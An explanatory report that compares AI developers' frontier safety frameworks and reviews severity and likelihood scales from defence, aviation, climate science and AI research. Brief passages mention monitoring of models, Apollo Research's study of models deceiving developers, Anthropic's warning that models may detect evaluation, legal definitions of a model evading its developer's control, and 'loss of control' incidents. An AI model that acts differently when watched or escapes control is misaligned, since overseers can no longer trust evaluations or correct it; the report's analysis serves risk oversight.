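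OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use, and again to move from internal use to public release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can access. "Sufficient" was also the key word in the 2025 framework, and OpenAI still doesn't define it with a number.

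OpenAI publishes more figures about its safeguards. In August it wrote that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These figures show effort and speed, but an estimate of risk would also need to include how often models attempt something dangerous and what share of those attempts the monitors miss.

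In OpenAI's latest proposal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Like a capability threshold, it would not require an estimate of probability.

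### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The fullest comparison of company frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how developers manage risk. The companies may have revised their frameworks since it was published.

xAI has the clearest definition of harm among the three. It wants to prevent misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It has no equivalent for loss of control. xAI also sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best risk model in any of the frameworks. Its commitment to act is much weaker. It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks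 are "material and unjustifiable".

Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and gives a threat scenario for each. It promises to stop development if its mitigations fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. This trigger is a kind of marginal risk, so if a competitor has already released a model with the same ability, Meta can argue that its own model enables nothing unique.

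Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model poses a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". It covers a wider range of threats than the other developers, including manipulation, and explains why it assigns each capability its level of security. It sets no criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models because it regards its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory.

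| Framework | Severe harm | Probability | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | A model reaches High or Critical capability |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | No figure, though OpenAI reports making estimates | A model reaches a new tier, or the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
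| Google DeepMind, as studied in 2025 | Undefined | None | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level |
| Meta, as studied in 2025 | A list of outcomes, such as widespread damage from fraud | None | A model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| xAI, as studied in 2025 | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None | xAI judges the risks "material and unjustifiable" |

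Even if every company published a probability, "a 1% risk of severe harm" would mean something different at each because their definitions differ. An attack that kills 75 people meets only the definition in OpenAI's newer document, and one that kills 150 meets only that definition and xAI's.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. They took their 65 criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), giving more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase such as "may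 consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve developers for each criterion would score 54% overall and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, its weakest area.

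Within that area the researchers looked for a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept. They want it in writing because a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, which outsiders can't easily examine. A written limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

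There are reasons to treat the low percentages with some caution. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, and an industry a few years old was unlikely to match aviation. They scored only whether a commitment is present, so a company can score well with a threshold that is far too high. They also ignored everything outside the frameworks, including developers' reports of test results for particular models. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which predates the Risk Reports. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

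Some of the findings hardly depend on the scoring. None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or publishes severity or probability scores for its risk scenarios. None sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high", and the chipmaker NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but neither appears to apply its method to specific scenarios.

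### How xAI fell from 57% to 13%

xAI's result was very different in an earlier index, published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. That index used nearly the same criteria for five of the companies.

| Score for setting a risk tolerance | July 2025 index | Twelve-company study |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 57% | 13% |
| Meta | 24% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 16% |
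| Anthropic | 7% | Below 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | Below 10% |

In the index, xAI received 90% for describing its risk tolerance in words, 75% for putting it at least partly in numbers, and 50% for expressing it as severity multiplied by probability. The other four companies received 0% on the last criterion.

The most likely explanation is that xAI changed its text. The index appeared while the framework was still a draft, and xAI issued the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds that xAI then removed. In July, the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

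Stricter marking may also explain some of the drop. OpenAI's score for defining its capability thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50% between the two assessments, although its framework had probably not changed. But OpenAI's score for risk tolerance stayed at 16%, so stricter marking alone doesn't easily explain xAI's 44-point drop. xAI's later score of 13% is also exactly what the index's weights produce for a company that scores 50% for its description in words and zero for numbers. xAI seems to have kept a number for the size of the harm and dropped whatever it had drafted about probability.

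### Seven omissions

Anyone who wants to use these documents to judge the risk of a catastrophe will find the same gaps in most of them.

- *Definitions of the rating words.* Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without explaining what counts as moderate. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025 because they played no part in its actual work.
- *The period.* According to OpenAI, the danger of a High model in biology is a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. A frequency needs a unit of time, and OpenAI doesn't give one.
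- *The range of uncertainty.* On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra "may" have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it believed that the model did. It did not publish how confident it was on either date. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a cautious way to make decisions, but it puts a model with a 10% chance of being over the line in the same class as one with a 90% chance.
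- *The spread of severity.* An attack with 150 deaths and one with ten million both meet xAI's definition, so a single probability for "more than 100 deaths" would hide how much of the risk comes from the worst cases.
- *The sum over several models.* OpenAI's advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for "the proposed deployment". Suppose the company accepts a risk of up to 0.5% and releases five models in a year, each with an independent 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every model passes, but the combined chance is about 1%.
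- *The link from test results to the rating.* OpenAI chooses in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". The next step, from a threshold and a set of safeguards to the remaining risk, is missing everywhere. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown in advance why its safeguards would keep the risk below its own limit.
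- *The redacted parts.* OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize its published results to protect safety or intellectual property. A reader who doesn't know what is missing can't tell how much the conclusion depends on it.

The last gap is starting to narrow. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that Altman had promised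 assessors the same access as employees.

Some of these gaps are much harder to close than others. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems scientists have not agreed on from those where organisations fail to follow known good practice. How test results relate to risk is still unsettled, since nobody has a reliable way to convert a score on a biology test into a probability of an attack. Leaving out a definition or time period is a failure to follow known practice, and a company could quickly supply both.

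### A warning to investors

Anthropic has been far more outspoken about catastrophe in its prospectus, which is written for people who may buy its shares. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Risk factors take up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, while the description of the business takes up 48. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277 pages for its own risk factors. Anthropic also warns that its models may detect when it is evaluating them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

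The warning of existential risks is compatible with a rating of "very low" because it concerns how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. An investor can't tell from it whether the chance is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. The Reuters report quotes no probability from the filing. Its only probability is a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

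### Reasons for silence

Some people think no numerical estimate for an AI catastrophe can be justified. Even a company that disagrees has practical reasons not to publish its estimates.

Security is the most respectable reason for not publishing estimates, because some of the evidence behind them would help an attacker. OpenAI also points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But these concerns mainly justify withholding the evidence, not the estimates. A terrorist would learn very little from "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", and the frameworks already describe the dangerous abilities in some detail. However, attackers might learn which model to try from a sudden tenfold rise in a published estimate, so a company may have good grounds for delaying an update until it has fixed the weakness.

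Publishing risk estimates exposes developers to legal risk. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that show a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawyer could use a published estimate to argue that a company knew about a danger and went ahead. The state can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which encourages developers to make vague promises that are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability. That answer will persuade regulators more than company lawyers, who may be more persuaded that secrecy offers limited protection. OpenAI has already said publicly that it estimates the probability of harm,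 and a court might order it to hand over the figures.

Competition may also discourage companies from publishing risk estimates. If one company publishes a risk of 1 in 1,000 and an equally dangerous rival publishes "very low", customers may choose the rival. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about pausing its training in September, and it wants common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. Common standards would also work for risk estimates if all companies had to publish them in the same form. Companies do release sensitive figures when they see a reason to. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, despite the commercial value of that information. Perplexity is easier to compare, though, because a developer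 can measure it. A risk estimate depends on judgement, and a company could choose flattering assumptions, so a common form would need outside checks to be fair to honest companies.

Companies may also fear that journalists will quote a figure without its conditions. This happened to Hubinger's estimate, which The Straits Times put in the caption of the main photograph above an article about his employer's official filing. The phrase "kill humans" leaves open whether he meant some people or everyone. Anthropic's caution did not prevent this, because reporters looking for a number will use whichever one they can find. A company that published its own estimate, stating the outcome and the period in the same sentence, would at least give them a better one to quote.

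## Severity and likelihood scales with written criteria

A rating such as "very low" is meaningful only if the developer writes down a test for it. Military engineers and aviation regulators have written such tests for decades, and climate scientists since the early 2000s. Their scales usually fit on a page, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the boundaries between levels. The same event can be "catastrophic" on one official scale and fall below the top level on another.

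### How to build a scale

The designer of a severity scale first chooses what to measure. "Severity" itself is too vague, and even "deaths" needs a rule about which deaths count. If an attack on a power grid kills 40 people immediately and 900 hospital patients over the next month, an assessor who counts only the immediate deaths will choose a different level from one who counts them all.

Designers usually set the boundaries between levels by factors of ten. Equal steps work badly because catastrophes vary so much in size. With steps of 100,000 deaths, an accident that kills three people would share the lowest level with one that kills 90,000. Factors of ten also suit limited evidence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that where records are scarce, assessors should estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude,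 instead of looking for precise probabilities. An assessor doesn't have to choose between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 7,000, because both are in the same band. If her range runs from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, it covers three bands and she should report all three.

Each level needs a test that independent assessors could apply in the same way. "Major disruption" is too vague, but "more than 100,000 people without electricity for over 48 hours" would work. Every possible value should also fall under exactly one level, but several of the scales below have gaps or overlaps.

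Finally, the designer checks whether separate assessors agree. Several people rate the same written scenarios without consulting each other, and the designer rewrites any test that they interpret differently. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Say two assessors rate 20 scenarios, and each calls 16 of them "low" and 4 "high". They agree on 14, or 70%. But two people who handed out those labels at random in the same proportions would agree 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

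(0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two assessors did barely better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for AI because developers rate nearly every risk as low, so raw agreement would be high under almost any scale.

### The US military's levels

American military engineers rate the hazards of weapons, vehicles and other equipment with the Department of Defense's 2012 standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. It has four levels of severity.

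| Severity | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | A death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible impact | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
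| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A hazard reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's tests. Each financial threshold is ten times the one below it. The Department of Defense raised them in this edition. In the previous edition, a loss of just over $1 million counted as catastrophic, so anyone comparing an old rating with a new one needs to know which edition the engineers used.

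The standard also has six probability levels, with separate descriptions for a single item and for a whole fleet. The numbers in the last column are an example from its appendix.

| Probability | Single item | Fleet | Example range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often during its life | Occurs continuously | At least 1 in 10 |
| B. Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
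| C. Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that engineers can assume it may never occur | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
| F. Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

The words and numbers are compatible only if engineers choose a suitable unit of exposure. A fault with a 5% chance of appearing over a vehicle's whole life is unlikely to occur "several times", but one with a 5% chance each month will occur about six times in ten years. The bands are also uneven. "Probable" and "occasional" each cover a factor of ten, while "remote" covers a factor of a thousand, so two "remote" hazards can have very different probabilities.

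This edition added "Eliminated", which engineers use for hazards they have found and removed altogether. An AI developer could perhaps use it for a model it has deleted, provided nobody has stolen a copy.

### What "extremely improbable" means in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines that phrase in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type, and in numbers, as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

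The FAA has three other probability terms, each spanning a factor of a hundred. The upper limit is 1 in 10 million per flight hour for "extremely remote", 1 in 100,000 for "remote" and 1 in 1,000 for "probable". Even a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight hour counts as "probable", since an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours in its life would have that failure about six times on average.

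The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a simple budget. When regulators devised it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

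(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

Dividing by 100 makes the limit on each failure meaningful. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each, a failure at the limit has a 6% chance of occurring during the fleet's lifetime. A hundred such failures would produce about six accidents. An AI developer that rates each of its threats separately similarly needs to divide a limit on total risk among them. Otherwise, it can accept every threat and end up with a total risk that it would have rejected.

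The FAA generally regards a calculated probability as insufficient on its own, because both the analysis and its inputs are uncertain, so it also wants engineering judgement. With rare exceptions, it won't accept that a failure is extremely improbable if a single fault could cause it, whatever the calculated probability. Sometimes it does without a probability altogether. Evacuations happen in so many different ways that nobody can determine the chance that emergency exits and similar equipment will fail to protect people, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. AI developers take a similar approach with capability thresholds, but the FAA reserves it for exceptional cases.

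### Five levels for harm from AI

One of the most detailed severity scales for AI comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

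MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project, has published the full scale, which covers ten types of harm. Four of them show how the scale works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
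| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

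The other six types are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, and human rights violations. If an event causes several types of harm, the expert uses the highest level any of them reaches.

Saeri and colleagues tested a draft on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. The draft set the lower limit of catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but the pilot showed that this was too low because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the limit to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, and they acknowledge that a loss between the two, such as $50 billion, now fits neither level.

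Six people are enough to find a mistake like that one, but they can't show that hundreds of experts understand the levels the same way. For other questions in the survey, the researchers counted a group of ratings as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one level of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They did not apply this test to severity because each expert had given a spread of probabilities, not a single level. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale itself.

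### What California and New York call catastrophic

California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, has a single line and no levels. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

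- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded some risks, such as those from lawful federal government activity. It also excluded risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind the law regulates). This second exclusion is a marginal-risk rule whose baseline is fixed as sources other than foundation models, so a developer can cite a library book that contains the same instructions but not a competitor's model.

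New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition. Its original threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary from the month the governor signed the Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought key definitions into line with California's. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, has the 50-person threshold, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions, and specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*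 (2026).

California also lowered its victim threshold. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier draft that set it at more than 100 people. Legislators in both states therefore halved the number of victims required and kept the billion-dollar threshold. The definitions specify how large a harm must be, but neither state attaches a probability to "foreseeable and material", so a company and a regulator could still disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a harm is a material risk.

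### One event on each scale

Suppose an AI model contributes to a cyberattack on a chemical plant. The resulting explosion kills 200 people and destroys property worth $3 billion.

| Scale | Label for this event | Where the highest label starts |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | 1 death, or $10 million |
| FAA, if an aircraft fault had killed 200 people | Catastrophic | 2 deaths |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Catastrophic, if the model acted in one of the listed ways | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
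| MIT study | Severe | More than 1 million deaths, or $100 billion |

The number of deaths that counts as "catastrophic" varies by a factor of a million across definitions. Each threshold makes some sense for its purpose. An engineer designing an armoured vehicle can reasonably treat any death as the worst outcome, while a researcher comparing 24 threats to the whole world needs categories more severe than a large industrial accident. Problems arise when a reader applies a probability from one scale to another. This explosion would count towards a "1% risk of catastrophe" under three of the definitions but not under MIT's, and it would fall well short of OpenAI's 2025 threshold for severe harm.

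Under the two state laws, the label also depends on how the attack happened, even if the death toll is the same. The event qualifies if the model broke into the plant without meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't if criminals directed the model at every step, because the rule on cyberattacks covers only models acting without such oversight and the rule on human-directed weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A prosecutor might argue that blowing up a chemical plant amounts to releasing a chemical weapon, but a developer could dispute that.

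Whether harm meets a criterion can also depend on whether incidents are counted separately or together. If ten attacks each kill 20 people and destroy $300 million of property, the total is 200 deaths and $3 billion, but none of the attacks crosses the legal line, which applies to single incidents. On MIT's scale, each attack causes "substantial" deaths but rates as "severe" overall because its financial loss is "severe". If the attacks caused no financial damage, an expert would have to decide whether to rate the harm over five years by the 20 deaths in each attack ("substantial") or the 200 in total ("severe").

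### The open top level

If the explosion had killed 20,000 people instead of 200, none of the labels would change. MIT's "severe" level covers about 100 to a million deaths, a factor of 10,000, while its range for financial loss spans only a factor of 100.

The top level is wider still and has no upper limit. It includes both a disaster that kills 1.1 million people and the extinction of more than eight billion. An epidemic that kills two million people and human extinction would therefore get the same rating on the published scale if each had a 1% chance of happening. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths for the epidemic and over 80 million for extinction, which would also leave nobody to rebuild or have children.

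Splitting the top level by factors of ten would produce five levels: 1 million to 10 million deaths, 10 million to 100 million, 100 million to 1 billion, more than 1 billion with survivors, and extinction. Extinction should have its own level even for people who see no difference between death tolls above a billion, because it is the only outcome from which recovery is impossible.

A scale that stops at "over a million" deaths may be enough for deciding which risks deserve attention first. Nobody has experience of a technological accident that killed ten million people, so experts might divide their points among five levels above a million almost arbitrarily. Saeri and colleagues were already asking for judgements about 24 risks, two scenarios and many kinds of victim, and a longer scale would have reduced participation. But researchers can't use answers on the shorter scale to estimate expected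 deaths, and can't easily compare them with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that an earlier forecasting tournament used "catastrophe" only for events with about 800 million deaths, so its lower probabilities are for a much rarer event.

### Deaths, money and democracy

Any scale that puts different harms on the same level treats certain amounts of them as equivalent. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths at the same level gives a rough dollar value per death. The military standard's catastrophic threshold implies $10 million per death. California's implies about $20 million per victim, including people with serious injuries. In MIT's scale, the value falls from $1 million per death at the "severe" level, which begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, to $100,000 at the catastrophic level, which begins at a million deaths or $100 billion.

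Using a death toll and a dollar loss as alternative tests for the same level doesn't necessarily put a price on a life, since either can be sufficient without the two being equally bad. This reasoning works for the state laws, where crossing the line only has to bring a risk within the law's scope. It is less convincing for a scale whose levels researchers average and rank, because averaging treats everything on a level as equal. On MIT's scale, a financial crash that costs $100 billion and kills nobody ranks above an epidemic that kills 900,000 people. US government agencies generally value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would make the epidemic about 90 times worse.

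Harm to rights and institutions has no natural unit. MIT's scale rates both widespread election interference and a broken leg as "minor". It rates an authoritarian takeover, an accident with 200 deaths and a leak of two million people's data as "severe". Leaks of that size happen every year, and most people would find it strange to class one with the chemical plant explosion, let alone with an attack that kills half a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a tyranny that nobody can remove, might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

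Their rule of using the highest level also distorts the ratings, because an event that is severe in one respect gets the same rating as one that is severe in all ten.

The easiest remedy is to report each kind of harm in its own column and not combine them. An assessor can report the chemical plant explosion as 200 deaths, $3 billion in losses and no lasting effect on democratic institutions, and readers can weigh these for themselves. But governments have one budget and must eventually compare the value of making chemical plants safer with that of making elections fairer. If experts don't say how much each kind of harm should count, a minister will decide that implicitly by choosing what to fund. An assessor who needs a single rating should therefore publish the separate columns and the weights used to combine them, so that readers who disagree with the weights can change them.

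### What people understand by "unlikely"

Even common likelihood words can mean very different odds to different people. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA's estimates of foreign threats, describes a 1951 example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent put the chance of an attack at 65%. This startled the official, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the text with him. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

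Kent proposed a scale to prevent this. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" would mean 30%, give or take 10. The lowest term, "almost certainly not", would mean 7%, give or take 5. The scale has no word for a 15% chance, a gap much like the missing $50 billion in MIT's scale. Some of Kent's colleagues disliked the idea, and he called them poets, in contrast to mathematicians like himself.

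Later experiments confirmed that the board's disagreement was typical. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes one in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports were given sentences that differed only in their probability phrase, and asked what percentage each conveyed. They broadly agreed about "better than even", but differed widely over most of the others.

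The best evidence about a published scale concerns the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments. Its reports use the following terms, from the panel's 2010 guidance.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
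| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so an event with a 3% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" at once. Authors normally pick the narrowest term that the evidence supports. The panel rates confidence on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. A climate scientist could easily misread a developer's "very low" as a rating of its evidence.

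Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether ordinary readers understand these terms. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, another could also consult the panel's table, and others saw a numerical range printed next to each term. Readers generally interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also differed widely from one another and varied with their views on climate change. Printing the ranges in the sentences made people's answers more consistent and closer to the official ranges, and helped people distinguish between terms.

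Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), with 25 samples of people from 24 countries, in 17 languages. In every sample, readers who could look up the table still interpreted the words as closer to the middle of the probability scale than the table specified. Readers who saw the range printed in the sentence did so less, though many still gave answers outside it.

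For AI, defining each likelihood rating in an appendix would therefore be better than not defining it, but the number should appear wherever the rating does. Readers' tendency to interpret ratings as closer to 50% would also make low ratings sound more alarming than intended. If a developer writes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100,000, many readers will probably assume a figure thousands of times higher.

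In three studies reported in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) found that people assign a higher probability to the same verbal phrase when the outcome is worse. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest a larger chance when it describes extinction than when it describes rain. Official scales also differ. In the US intelligence community's *Analytic Standards* (2015), "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so an event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but too probable for that term in a climate report.

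None of these scales would be much use for an AI catastrophe, because they have too few levels for low probabilities. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. It would apply to both a 0.5% chance of a million deaths, which means 5,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 10 million chance, which means 0.1. Climate scientists rarely have to distinguish between such small probabilities, but a company that accepts a small risk of mass death must do so routinely.

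### The period and the unit

The choice of period can change the label too. If an event has the same independent chance *p* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this comes to 4.9% over five years, 9.6% over ten and 39% over fifty. On the climate panel's scale, the narrowest label that fits is "exceptionally unlikely" for one year, "extremely unlikely" for five, "very unlikely" for ten and "about as likely as not" for fifty. A company could therefore make the risk sound smaller by choosing a shorter period, without saying anything false.

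The formula also works in reverse. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years from an expert in the MIT survey is equivalent to about 2.1% a year. The risk from AI may well not be constant, because models improve and more people use them, so a yearly rating can be accurate when a company publishes it and still be a poor guide to risk over the decade. For example, a risk of 0.1% in the first year that triples every year comes to about 12% over five years, whereas a constant 0.1% comes to only 0.5%.

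Other units cause larger errors. Suppose a developer adopted aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use. A million copies of a model running around the clock accumulate 8.8 billion hours in a year, so the limit would permit almost nine catastrophes annually. Because AI use can expand so fast, the limit has to apply to everything the company runs in a calendar year.

A usable likelihood scale for AI catastrophes could have just five levels, with boundaries a factor of ten apart. "High" might mean a chance above 1 in 100 a year, followed by "moderate", "low", "very low" and, below 1 in 100,000, "extremely low". "Very low" would then mean between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year from all of a company's models together. Companies might prefer other words or boundaries, and even a "very low" likelihood may be far too high to accept, such as a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of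 killing a million people. But the scale would at least let outsiders see what risk a company had accepted.

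## Risk matrices and their faults

Assessors usually use a risk matrix to turn a scenario's likelihood and severity levels into a decision. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating in every cell. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) lists highway construction, counter-terrorism and drinking water among its uses. Anyone can learn the method in a few minutes, but it can rank a small danger above a large one even when the assessor has put both in the correct cells.

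### How a matrix works

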